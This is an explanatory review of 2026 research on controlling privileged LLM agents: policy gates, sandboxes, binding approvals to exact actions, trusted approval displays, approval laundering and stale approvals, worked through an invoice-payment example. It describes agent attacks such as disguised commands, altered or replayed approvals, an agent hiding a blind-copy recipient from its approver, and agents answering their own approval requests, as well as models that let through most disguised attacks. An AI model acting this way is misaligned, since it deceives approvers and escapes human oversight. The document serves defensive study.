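In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured each part of this architecture separately. The system governs an agent that runs commands and changes files on a Windows computer. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate with 17 rules allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human. An executor runs what the gate has allowed, and an auditor reviews the log. Jing named the design after the Three Departments of imperial China, which drafted, reviewed and carried out government orders.

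The 313 test cases comprise 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations such as deleting protected files, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attempts to alter an approved action or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate breakdowns such as a missing policy file. Jing fixed the set before testing eight versions of the system. The main results concern the disguised operations, of which 117 could actually run. Five versions are directly comparable:

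| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Fixed rules read the command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 0% |
| Executor also rechecks the file's bytes | 30.8% | 0% |
| Operating-system sandbox added | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Disguising a target usually means writing it another way, such as with a shortened file name or a link to a protected folder. The fixed rules stopped 64 of the 115 attacks that succeeded without a gate. The full architecture stopped 15 more, but it differed from the fixed-rules version in several parts, so the experiment doesn't show which part was responsible.

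One of the other three versions accepted only typed requests. Just 18 attacks applied to it, too few for a fair comparison, and four succeeded. Another version was an intermediate step. Jing warns against reading the third as an estimate of how real models behave.

These figures count a referral to a human as permission, as if the agent had approved its own request, so a careful human might have stopped more attacks. The system's separate false-allow rate, the share of dangerous operations it wrongly permitted, improved much less, from 31.1% with fixed rules to 23% in the final version.

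#### What the sandbox contributed

The sandbox restricts where a program can write, no matter how the agent phrases the command. It stopped 27 of the 36 disguised attacks that got past everything else. It works without review or consent, so a company that copied only the approval steps should not expect a rate of 7.7%.

The sandbox also caused all six refusals among the 54 normal tasks, because its rules about which folders the agent could use differed from the gate's. Jing at first counted 11 refusals, then removed five in which the analysis had misclassified file reads as writes. With so few tasks, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

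The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves, not from running every attack. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, five of the 66 that could be judged took effect, or 7.6%. The close match is misleading, because none of the five attacks that the model predicted would succeed was among the five that did, and its predicted rate for the same 66 attacks was only 3%. Of the five real successes, three deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and one result was contaminated by the agent's temporary files. The fifth was a genuine escape that deleted a file on a different drive without warning.

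Better evidence for the sandbox comes from 88 attacks that Jing ran both with and without it. The sandbox blocked 45 attacks that ran when it was removed, and no attack ran with the sandbox but was blocked without it.

#### Altered files, reused approvals and hidden defects

Rechecking the file's bytes made no difference against disguised commands, but it helped block actions that an attacker alters after approval. When the executor compared the exact bytes about to run with those the gate had approved, the share of these attacks it blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3%. Before Jing added this check, two of seven altered files deleted a decoy when run for real, and afterwards none of the seven ran. Making each approval valid only once raised the share of blocked replays (attempts to reuse an old approval) from 77.8% to 100%.

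By running the tests, Jing found four defects that design review had not caught, including the missing byte check and the reusable approvals. The third was a programming error that made two kinds of typed request fail every time. The system recorded each failure as a refusal, so the error looked like strict checking. The fourth was in the log, which lost 9.7% of records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.3% when eight did. Jing stopped the losses by adding a lock, which made each write about 4.5 times slower.

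The system failed closed in 87.5% of the 32 deliberate breakdowns, so even a design meant to refuse whenever something breaks did not always do so.

#### Telling the model to ask first

Jing also tested a simpler alternative, which was to instruct the model to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 of the cases five times under this instruction. Based on each model's majority answer, Claude let through 89.8% of the disguised attacks, DeepSeek 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. Claude failed to carry out one of 30 normal tasks and the others carried out all of them, so the instruction interfered less with ordinary work than the sandbox did. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

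Comparing these rates with 7.7% exaggerates the architecture's advantage. Jing again counted a question to the user as permission, although the instruction told the models to ask. About a third of GPT-6 Astra's answers across all cases were such questions, and a real person could have said no. The models also had no sandbox, so it is fairer to compare their rates with the 43.6% or 30.8% of attacks that the system allowed without a sandbox. Even then, the models given the instruction allowed at least twice the share of attacks that the system did, though the two tests used different samples.

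One author, Jing, designed the system, wrote the attacks and ran everything on a single computer, so another team might get quite different rates. Jing did not test collusion, such as an agent and an approver working together. Every test began with a dangerous action already proposed, so the results don't show how often a real agent would propose one.

### Writing a program without being able to run it

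In Jing's system, the agent can write a file and then have it run once the gate approves. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system from Amazon that can assign writing and running code to different agents. A builder agent may write and compile source code but may not run the result. A runner agent receives the compiled program, identified by a fingerprint of its exact bytes. The runner cannot change the program, has no network access and can write only to a fresh output folder.

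Suppose the builder reads a web page containing planted instructions and writes harmful code. The code does nothing until somebody hands it to the runner, so a reviewer has a chance to stop it first. If the runner reads planted instructions instead, it still cannot change the program.

L3M applies the same principle to a Makefile, a file that lists the commands for building a program. An agent may edit the file, but a human must approve the exact version before it runs, and any later edit cancels the approval. The exception is a restricted kind of Makefile in which the system writes every command itself.

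Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the separation has gaps. Compiling can run code, so the build needs its own sandbox. L3M doesn't require separate builder and runner agents. It also lets an agent write small programs and use them as tools. These programs get only the permissions the agent already has, so they add no authority. But the agent can run many of them without anyone else's consent, as long as the system can undo their effects or a human has limited their reach in advance.

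Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved properties of individual checks, for example that no agent can grant authority to itself, but did not prove that the whole system is safe. Their experiments measured how much the restrictions reduced the agent's task performance, not whether they blocked attacks. On 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, L3M scored 41.7% when the agent could run arbitrary commands without review. The score fell to 27% when the agent had only tools whose effects the system could undo or a human had limited in advance. All runs used Claude Opus 5 with three attempts per task.

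Claude Code scored 59.5% on the same tasks with its permission checks switched off. The L3M agent that scored 41.7% could also run arbitrary commands, and nobody had yet tuned the system, so restricted authority probably doesn't explain the gap between the two scores. The drop from 41.7% to 27% is a better measure of the restriction's effect. It is steep because so much programming work depends on running arbitrary commands. An agent that pays invoices needs only a few kinds of action, and a company can define a typed request for each, so the same restriction should reduce its performance much less.

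## Making an approval cover one exact action

An executor that waits for the manager's consent can still send the wrong payment, because the consent may not specify which payment it covers. Suppose the manager calls the supplier, confirms the new account and sincerely approves the 48,000-euro transfer. The outcome can still differ from what the manager meant in at least four ways:

- The amount changes. The approval refers only to "the invoice", and the agent then submits a transfer of 84,000 euros.
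- The payee changes. The agent replaces the confirmed account number after the manager has approved.
- The display omits a field. The manager sees the supplier's name and the amount, but not the account number, which is a thief's.
- The approved action starts other steps. The manager approves "post this invoice", and the accounting software also pays everything else in the same batch.

Binding the approval to the exact content of the payment prevents changes to the amount or payee. To prevent omissions, the company has to control what the manager sees. Hidden further steps are the hardest problem, and nobody has a complete solution.

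### Binding the approval to the payment

European rules for remote payments already require a simple form of binding. The code a payer enters must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and a change to either invalidates the code. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, extend this idea to any action an agent can request. Their gateway, ASU (short for Agent Step-Up), combines the policy service and the executor. It would handle the invoice as follows:

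1. The agent requests the transfer. The gateway turns the request into a canonical record, which means that the same action always produces the same text. It puts the fields in a fixed order, writes values in a standard form and rejects any field it doesn't recognise.
2. The gateway computes a digest of the record, a short fingerprint of its contents. Changing one digit of the account number produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one.
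3. The gateway stores the record, which includes an expiry time, and creates an approval number and a random single-use number. It then shows the payment to the manager on a phone.
4. The manager approves, and the phone uses a passkey to sign the digest together with both numbers.
5. The gateway verifies the signature, marks the approval as used and makes the payment from its stored record. If the agent resubmits the request with different details, the digests don't match and the gateway refuses.

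A separate executor should recompute the digest from the payment it is about to make. For the digests to match, the executor and the program that computed the original must write every value identically. Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's otherwise strong approval design writes decimal numbers in a way specific to one programming language. Three of five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in a program written in another language. This mistake blocks legitimate actions but doesn't let altered ones through.

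Each part of the approval prevents a different substitution:

| Part of the approval | In the invoice example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and currency | 48,000 euros | The agent raises the amount |
| Destination account | The account the supplier confirmed | The agent redirects the payment |
| Other fields | Supplier and invoice number | The money settles a different invoice |
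| Digest of any attached file | The payment file for the bank | The agent swaps the file's contents |
| Agent and session | The payment agent, in today's run | Another agent uses the approval |
| Single-use number | A random number | One approval pays the invoice twice |
| Expiry time | 15 minutes after approval | An old approval releases a payment months later |

The file digest is easy to forget. Jing added it only after testing, because the first version checked only the agent's stated intent. The 15-minute figure comes from UT Austin's slides, where people must approve exact effects, "never a goal". In their example, a university agent publishes a make-up quiz. The record lists the course, the student, the opening and closing times and a digest of the questions. It also lists conditions that must still hold when the quiz goes out, because an approval that was right when given can stop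 being valid.

Binding guarantees that the company pays the account the manager approved, but not that the account number came from a trustworthy source. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) adds a requirement for the source. A company using this design could mark the destination account as a protected field, which text from an outsider may fill only through a specific, validated route. The executor's gate then requires authority for the protected fields, for the exact effect and for making the call at all, all tied to the same record. In 400 test runs on software projects, Santos-Grueiro observed no action that escaped these checks, and the agent safely completed 231 of the tasks.

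Kodathala and colleagues tested how approvals are bound to actions, using scripted attacks and simulated approvers. When an approval covered only a run or a session, the attacking agent always succeeded in changing the action's details after approval, reusing the approval or extending a standing permission to a new recipient. All of these attacks failed against ASU. That result follows almost directly from ASU's design, so it is more informative to ask how many existing products bind an approval to one exact action.

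Researchers examined ten runtimes, the software on which developers build agents, and in eight they could test whether an approval was bound to the exact action. In four of those, the action could change after a person had approved it. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run the action as it appears in the saved state when the agent resumes, so anyone who can change that state can change an approved payment. Three runtimes passed the test and one passed in part. In five, restoring an earlier saved state let one approval take effect twice. A careful developer can close several of these gaps, but the default pause for approval does not close them.

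### What the approver sees

A manager cannot tell from a digest where the money is going, so a program has to describe the payment in words. If the agent writes the description, the manager may approve one payment while the executor carries out another. In trusted rendering, software that the agent cannot influence writes this description from the canonical record.

In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent added a blind copy to an outside address and described the email accurately except for that copy. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the email when they read the agent's description, but refused when they read a card that ASU built from the record, with both recipients in its title.

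ASU's card also puts quotation marks around text values and reveals invisible characters, which an agent could otherwise use to push part of a value off the screen. Field names the agent chose appear in a separate section, so the agent can't pass off a value of its own as "Verified". The agent's explanation goes in a closed box with a warning that it may be false. Above all, two different actions must never produce the same card.

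Existing software can break this last rule. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's operator ask the user a question through a form. In a test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical forms, and both went through after the user accepted. The standard already directs developers to another method for sensitive requests. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the signature covers the payee's identifier, but a sample card displays a name the merchant chose, so two payees can look the same. The manager would face the same problem if the card showed the supplier's familiar name but no account number.

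The agent must also be unable to answer its own approval request. If it asks "Pay this invoice?" in its own chat, anyone who can write there can reply yes. Kodathala and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week security exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. A one-time code from a phone comes from outside the chat but isn't tied to a specific payment, so an agent that obtains the code can use it for a different one. ASU sends the card directly to the approver's phone and gives the agent only an approval number and the outcome.

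Even a phone signature proves only what the phone signed, which may differ from what the manager saw. A passkey signs the digest without showing what it stands for, so an intruder who controls the approval page could display one payment and collect a signature for another.

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for checking security proofs, to prove that ASU executes a challenged action only if the human approved it. The proof assumes that the page is honest, that the human bases the decision on the card and not on the agent's explanation, and that the agent cannot register a passkey in the human's name. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

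#### How much the card helped

The researchers replayed 609 attacks from AgentDojo in which the agent described the action the user wanted while requesting a harmful one. A simulated approver that compared the display with the user's task let through 54% of the attacks when it read the agent's description and 3% when it read ASU's card. Those 3% were actions that the policy allowed without asking anyone. Another simulated approver, which believed any of the agent's words it saw, let through 54% even with the card. Removing the card's explanation box reduced this to 5%.

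An incomplete card also gave less protection. A simulated approver that sometimes overlooked differences let through 20% of attacks when the card showed only the payee and amount, as ordinary payment codes do, compared with 6% for the full card. The executor bound every field in both cases, so the difference came from what the approver could see.

Across 23 kinds of attack, the 15 language models caught 30% when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. However, they refused 16% of harmless requests when they read the card, and none when they read the description. Of the 103 refusals, 88 were objections to placeholder text that stood in for the contents of a real message. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. A fuller card gives a careful approver more to object to, so companies have to choose how to present long messages and attachments. The study had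 no human participants, so it doesn't show what helps human managers judge a card.

Two results went against the design. Showing the same card on the agent's own computer worked as well as showing it on a phone, except in a test of standing permissions, which only the phone version offered. None of the attacks took over the computer's display, so the tests could not show the phone's main advantage. An agent that kept sending requests also succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human, even with limits on how often it could ask.

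### Approval laundering

A bank transfer does roughly what its fields specify, but a computer command can start other programs, which read their own instructions from files the approver never saw. Two papers from 2026 call the resulting problem approval laundering, but they use the term differently. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) applies it whenever the software around an agent executes something other than what a person approved. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that the approval record names the right command but omits some of its effects.

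Wang divided the problem into six classes and tested each on Claude Code, including two versions of the tool class, using harmless tasks and no planted instructions. Wang then replayed most of the recorded runs with an approval token, which uses a secret key to bind the approval to the approving person, agent, session, tool, arguments, permitted scope and expiry time.

| Class | What went beyond the approval | Runs affected | With the token |
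|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command read a file that the permission did not name | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | An approved command saved an extra file | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Temporal | A permission from an earlier session still worked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tool, same name | A different program ran under an approved command's name | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Tool, different name | The agent tried a tool that nobody had approved | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
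| Delegation | A helper agent used the main agent's permission | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Semantic | The description omitted the file that the command touched | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The argument test shows a limit of binding. The user had approved one exact command, which commits changes to a project's history. The project contained a hook, a script that runs automatically before each commit, and this hook added every changed file to the commit. In nine runs, the commit therefore included a notes file the user had not meant to save. In eight of the nine, the agent ran exactly the approved command, so the command's digest would have matched. Checking whether the project had changed since the approval would not have helped either, because the hook was already there.

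In the tool test, a substitute program had the same name as a command that only reads files. In one run, the model declined to write anything because it reasoned that it shouldn't use permission to read as a way to write. But it had already run the command, and the substitute program had changed a file.

These rates don't show how often such things happen in ordinary work, because Wang built each setting to contain the hazard, tested one product with one model, and simulated the earlier session in the temporal test. The results also depend on Wang's own rule for what a permission covers. Someone who lets an agent run a project's tests may well expect the tests to read other files, and then the scope result is not a failure. The argument result is harder to dismiss, since few people would expect a command to save a file they had left out.

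In Wang's prototype, the token's secret key sat in a file that the agent could have read, so an agent that found the key could have made its own approvals.

### What the approval record leaves out

To measure how many effects were missing from approval records, Zhang and colleagues compared 111 records with what the approved commands then did. They sorted the effects into six kinds, such as starting a program, changing a file or using the network, and counted a record as having a gap if it left out any kind that occurred.

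When judged by the fields in the record alone, 40 of the 111 had a gap. General knowledge of what each command does reduced this to 17, and reading the project's own files, which were available before the decision, reduced it to 13. In 11 runs on public software projects, the same two steps reduced the number from 10 to 2 and then to 0.

In the runs on public projects, the information missing from the record was available elsewhere. When an agent asked to install the software that Vite, a web development tool, depends on, the record listed only running a program. The installer also changed files, as anyone familiar with installers could have predicted. In two other runs, the record listed a tool for looking up documentation. Only the project's configuration file showed that the tool ran on a remote server, so using it required network access.

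The figure of 40 in 111 is not an estimate of how often real approvals are incomplete. The sample included 40 control records, none of which had a gap, and all 13 remaining gaps were in test programs the researchers had prepared. The study also did not prove that any of the 40 gaps led to an unauthorised action. In eight cases there was evidence that someone had permitted the command, but the researchers could never fully link the approved content to what ran.

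They also proved a limit on any policy that relies on the record alone. In one experiment, they used the same command, "npm run build", in two copies of a project that differed only in the script the command started. One script wrote a file, and the other also contacted a network address. Suppose the company allows changes to files but forbids network access. A policy based only on the command has to treat the two cases alike. If it allows the command with probability p, it is right with probability p in the harmless case and 1 − p in the forbidden one. These probabilities cannot both equal 1, so even a policy that decides at random cannot guarantee the right answer in both cases.

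### The price of asking about hidden effects

The obvious remedy is to predict the effects and include them in the record before anyone approves it. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that predicts effects from a project's files. They tested it on 18 tasks from projects that were new to it, and 17 of the tasks ran. Adding the predictions to the records reduced missing effects from 10 to 3.

However, the policy required another approval in 17 of the 18 cases. In nine of the 17 tasks that ran, the command had only the kinds of effects it already implied, so the extra request gave the approver no new information about what happened. A narrower rule, which required another approval only when the prediction added an effect or a warning, reduced the requests to seven. But it made no extra request in two of the seven cases where the command alone gave an incomplete picture. The researchers devised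 this rule after seeing the results, so it might do worse on new tasks.

A company could reduce the number of requests by letting managers approve similar actions in advance. ASU offers a permission of this kind that lets the agent vary the amount up to a cap and reword free text, but not change the recipient or account. In the scripted tests, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 20% to none when a simulated approver read the card but sometimes missed a changed recipient. But it raised the share from 30% to 70% when the approver often approved without reading, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

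A command's behaviour is hard to predict because it can depend on scripts that start other scripts, compiled programs that people can't easily read, and what a remote server sends back. People can also write code that hides its purpose. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote their network script in five ways, a policy based on the predictions blocked three versions and let two through.

### Running the command before approving it

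A system can run the command in isolation and observe its effects instead of predicting them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called Caper, for agents that write software. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and records changed files, attempted connections and any access to passwords or keys. An AI approver compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the approver accepts them, Caper keeps the result without running the command again, so the approved effects inside the workspace are the ones that happened. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the saved copy.

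Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool would secretly delete or overwrite a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of the safe versions.

In a comparison using the same AI approver, observed effects led to far fewer unnecessary refusals than predicted effects, but not to less harm. When the approver read only the conversation and the command, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and it blocked 61.8% of their safe twins. Predictions of the effects reduced harm to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because a prediction left it unsure whether the harm would really occur. With observed effects, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks,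 and the approver blocked only 1% of the safe twins.

The method works only for effects that the system can contain and undo, which rules out a real bank transfer. A company could run "post this invoice" on a copy of its accounting system and see that the software would pay the whole batch, but the copy would have to behave like the original. A program might also detect the test environment or delay the harm until after the test. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt in these ways.

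### Permitted actions that add up

Even when an approval covers one exact action, the approver can miss what that action does in combination with earlier ones. For example, an agent might have permission to export the supplier register and to email files to an outside accountant. If it does both, it can send every supplier's bank details out of the company, although neither step looks wrong by itself.

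*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the approver this combined consequence. The system tracks where data came from and what the agent has already done, then shows the history relevant to the pending action. A full log contains the same facts, but the approver would have to piece them together. When the researchers used the system to block actions, it sharply reduced unsafe effects.

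For payments, a running total catches the simplest version of the problem, in which an agent splits a large payment into small ones. By default, ASU requires a new approval once a user's agents have taken five actions or spent 200 dollars within ten minutes, and no standing permission can override this. In the scripted tests, splitting always succeeded without the running total and never with it. A ten-minute limit would not stop five payments of 9,600 euros spread over a week, so the accounts department would also need longer-term totals for each supplier and each destination account.

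## Keeping an approval valid until the action takes effect

Suppose the manager approves the 48,000-euro transfer at ten in the morning, and the company sends its payments to the bank in one batch at four. At noon the supplier calls back to say its new account isn't open yet, and the manager withdraws the approval. The payment hasn't changed, so its digest still matches the one the manager signed. If the executor checked the approval at ten and doesn't check again, the transfer still goes to the bank at four.

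Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, and ordinary software has it too. Jenkins (2024), a project that makes software for building and testing programs, disclosed that users could rerun an old build after someone had withdrawn approval for its script. Agents widen the gap because they may plan, wait or hand work to other agents between reading an approval and using it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the problem in agents and used 66 tasks. Its three defences together reduced the share of runs with such a fault only from 12% to 8%.

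An approval can also become outdated without anyone withdrawing it. Suppose 50,000 euros remain in the month's budget when the manager receives the request, and another agent spends 20,000 while the manager is on the phone to the supplier. The payment would have fit the old budget but now takes the company over its limit. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) explains why ordinary safeguards against conflicting updates can miss this. The two payments may come from different bank accounts and share only the budget.

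An expiry time limits how long a stale approval stays usable, but it's hard to choose a good one. *Approved Too Late* (2026) took verdicts on proposed actions in five simulated systems and worked out what each would have been eight steps later. Between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts had changed, depending on the system, so an expiry time that suits one kind of action can be far too long for another.

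### One complete, current justification

The most developed answer is commit-time authorization, which Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, first proposed in July. At the moment an action becomes permanent, at least one complete and current justification must cover that exact action. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows for the invoice | Who vouches for it |
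|---|---|---|
| Grant | The manager's approval of this payment is still in force | Approval service |
| Premise | The supplier's record is still at the version the manager approved | Supplier register |
| Dependency | The warehouse has confirmed delivery | Warehouse system |
| Binding | The payment about to go out is the one the manager approved | Payment system |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled this payment run | The software that runs the agents |

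Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The company decides which of the other three matter for each kind of action. The agent can pass along an approval's identifier, but it can't supply the evidence. Trusted software collects that evidence as signed statements from the systems that hold the authoritative records.

An action can proceed on one complete justification, even if others are no longer valid. If two managers have each approved the same payment and one withdraws their approval, the payment can still go ahead on the other's. A company that wants both managers to consent has to list the second approval as required evidence.

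The executor must also check the evidence and make the change in one indivisible step, usually by locking the records until it has finished. Otherwise someone can withdraw the approval after the check but before the change. Santos-Grueiro tested this on three small services, with 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised actions for each type of check. All 12 unauthorised actions took effect when there was no check, and nine did when the service only reread the state of the item it was about to change. None did when the service checked all the evidence in the same step as the change. The authorised actions took effect in every version.

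In this test, a service that did the full check itself was just as safe without CommitGate, the program Santos-Grueiro wrote to select a valid justification. But CommitGate could also report which piece of evidence was missing.

### When two invalid approvals pass as one valid one

Requiring a single complete justification guards against evidence pooling, a less obvious failure. Suppose payment requests name only the supplier, and the executor looks up the account number in the supplier register.

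The manager gives approval 3 for the invoice while the register is at version 7, which lists the supplier's old account. Then the bank notice arrives and a clerk enters the new account, which creates version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for the same payment under version 8, but then calls the supplier, learns that the notice was false and revokes approval 4. Nobody remembers to revoke approval 3 or restore the old account.

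| | Is the approval in force? | Does it match version 8 of the register? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it was for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |
| Evidence from both | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 |

An executor that checks each condition separately finds a live approval and a statement that names the current version. It relies only on genuine statements, yet it pays 48,000 euros to the thief even though no live approval covers a payment under version 8.

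The check's logic is wrong because it lets different approvals meet different conditions. It should require at least one approval that meets every condition.

Santos-Grueiro prevents pooling by requiring every statement to identify the justification it belongs to, so the executor can reject a mixture. The approval could instead name the register version. Including the account number in the approved payment would also stop this theft, but it wouldn't help if the changed fact were outside the payment, such as a legal dispute against the supplier recorded in version 8.

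In a test with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, the software rejected a pooled justification but accepted it after Santos-Grueiro removed the rule against mixing. Pooling has appeared only in cases constructed to demonstrate it, and there is no record so far of anyone losing money to it. It is still a flaw to avoid when several services supply the evidence.

### Passing an approval between services

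An executor can lock the approval and the supplier record together if both are in one database, but they are often in separate ones. For example, different vendors may run the company's approval service and its payment system, and neither can lock the other's records.

Rereading both services just before acting doesn't solve this. Santos-Grueiro had five models prepare changes to a ticket system whose approvals were in a separate service, then superseded or withdrew the approval at different moments. All 15 runs of each combination had the same result:

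| Last check before the change | Approval lost before the check | Approval lost after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change made | Change made |
| Version of the ticket only | Change made | Change made |
| Ticket and approval, read separately | Refused | Change made |
| Reservation from the approval service | Refused | Refused |

The reservation in the last row is a short-lived permission that carries the approval from one service to the other. For the invoice it would work as follows:

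1. CommitGate finds a complete justification for the payment.
2. The approval service checks that justification against its own records. If the approval is still in force, the service issues a reservation that names the exact payment, the version of the supplier record, an expiry time and a single-use number.
3. The executor confirms that the reservation is genuine and unexpired and that the payment and record version match. It marks the number as used in the same step as the payment.

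The drawback is that the approval service can't recall a reservation it has issued. If the manager withdraws the approval a moment later, the executor may still pay until the reservation expires. Clock errors can extend this delay. Suppose a reservation lasts for a time τ and each clock may be wrong by up to ε. If the approval service's clock is ahead by ε, the service sets the expiry ε too late. If the executor's clock is behind by ε, the executor treats the reservation as valid for another ε. The payment can therefore take effect up to τ + 2ε after the approval service issued the reservation. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, the longest delay is 11 seconds.

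The executor would still detect a change to the supplier record during those 11 seconds, because it checks the version itself. It wouldn't detect a cancellation of the payment run, because only the approval service checked for that, at step 2. A company that needs withdrawals to take effect immediately has to build revocable reservations or make both services commit together.

The idea is old. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed time-limited rights for computers that keep local copies of shared files, and found that short leases performed well. But reservations can be too short. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, 16 workers shared a single process, and a typical request took 342 milliseconds from issue to use. Almost none finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime, compared with about 96% when each worker had its own process. A longer lifetime gives slow requests more time, but it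 also increases the damage that can be done under an approval after it has been withdrawn.

A longer lifetime doesn't help when several requests depend on the same record and each one changes it. When all 16 workers held reservations for the same version of one record, the first change made the other 15 reservations obsolete.

#### Actions already under way

A bank transfer has one more gap, because the bank won't take part in a transaction on the company's database. If the connection drops after the executor sends the payment request, the company can't tell whether the bank made the payment. Peng and Wu suggest recording the intended payment first, sending it with an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeat, and keeping the money set aside until the company learns the outcome. They haven't built this yet. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) likewise recommends recording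 the request, its authorization and the fact that its outcome is unknown, so that later decisions can allow for a payment that may already have happened.

Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop its payments either. If the company finds that planted instructions have hijacked the agent, it can end the program and revoke the agent's credential, but a payment already in another service's queue can still go out. Zhu and Wang ran small tests of this with scheduled actions in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026). The late action took effect in both runs that only cancelled the task, and in one run that only withdrew the authority at its source. It failed in both runs that also put a barrier at the point where the action would take effect.

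Their method also has to account for messages in transit between services, and it returns an uncertain result if any service can't list what it still has pending. Work can continue if a different, valid authorization supports it. No method can recall money or information that has already reached its recipient.

### Holding the facts still while a manager decides

Checking again at the last moment prevents a bad payment, but it can waste the manager's work. If another agent has used up the budget in the meantime, the company has to refuse a payment that the manager spent an hour reviewing.

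Alternatively, the system can set aside 48,000 euros of the budget when the request goes to the manager. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that the system must check how much is left and set the amount aside in one step, or two agents could both claim the same remaining money.

Peng and Wu compared the two methods in a simulation in which competing requests arrived during a one-second wait for approval. Checking again at the end prevented overspending, but the competing requests used up the budget first and every pending approval failed. Setting the money aside preserved every approval and didn't slow down unrelated work with up to eight teams sharing the system. With 64 teams, 12.4% of unrelated work finished during the wait, compared with 18% when the system only checked again at the end. Every approval failed under the second check because the test gave each one a competitor.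 An accounts department would lose far fewer, although its managers take much longer than a second to approve a request, which leaves more time for competing requests to arrive.

Peng and Wu then simulated 256 purchases with shared budgets and stock. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit tracked each agent's costs but did not protect team budgets and stock records between approval and purchase. It completed about 72 purchases on average, of which nearly 13 no longer met the rules. Peng and Wu's own system completed about 71, all valid, whether it set amounts aside or checked again at the end. So protecting the budgets blocked almost no legitimate purchases in this test.

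### Choosing which changes cancel an approval

If any change to the supplier's record cancelled the approval, a corrected postcode would send the payment back to the manager. Santos-Grueiro found this problem in the LangChain tests, where the policy tied each approval to the whole ticket. A change to a field nobody had read caused three or four refusals for each model. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) compared tying approvals to everything on record with tying them only to the facts behind the decision. Both methods caught all 15 stale approvals in the main test. In a separate stress test, the first method required 74 repeat reviews and the second required none.

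Leaving out a fact that matters is worse, because every check then passes and the executor makes the payment. Shu (2026) measured this in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* with a similar last-moment check. Of 10,302 proposed actions, 4,403 became invalid after approval, and a check made only at approval time let all of these through. At the last moment, checking only the action's contents let through 61% of them, and checking only the authorization let through 39%. Checking both let through none and kept every valid action. But the same full check let through 25% of 2,560 attacks written by another team, mostly because the attacks relied on facts it didn't track.

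Shu also rebuilt an earlier version of Santos-Grueiro's design, and the rebuilt version let through 44.5% of those attacks. Santos-Grueiro replies that it used a different policy and executor, and that the attacks test conditions outside the original design. That is a fair objection to comparing the two designs, but it also confirms that the protection depends on someone having listed the right facts.

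### Seventeen faults in released products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, which all run agents, to find out whether these mistakes occur in real products. In each case, the product carried out an action that its approval didn't cover, and the vendor has since fixed the fault.

In 12 cases nothing had changed after the approval, but the product had failed to bind the approval to the exact action. It had shown, recorded or matched too little detail about the action, for example by displaying a command without all its arguments or by accepting approval for one computer as approval for another.

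The other five were stale approvals:

- someone could rewrite an approved script before it ran;
- an approved command could start a different program after a change to the list of places where the computer looks for programs;
- an approved folder could turn into a link to another folder;
- an approved entry for an outside tool stayed approved after someone edited the command it ran;
- an action waiting in a queue could run after the operator had tightened the rules.

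GitLab's *GHSA-wj55-88gf-x564* (2026) describes the last of these in OpenClaw, which delivered queued actions without first checking them against the current rules. This case is the closest of the five to the 4 p.m. payment batch.

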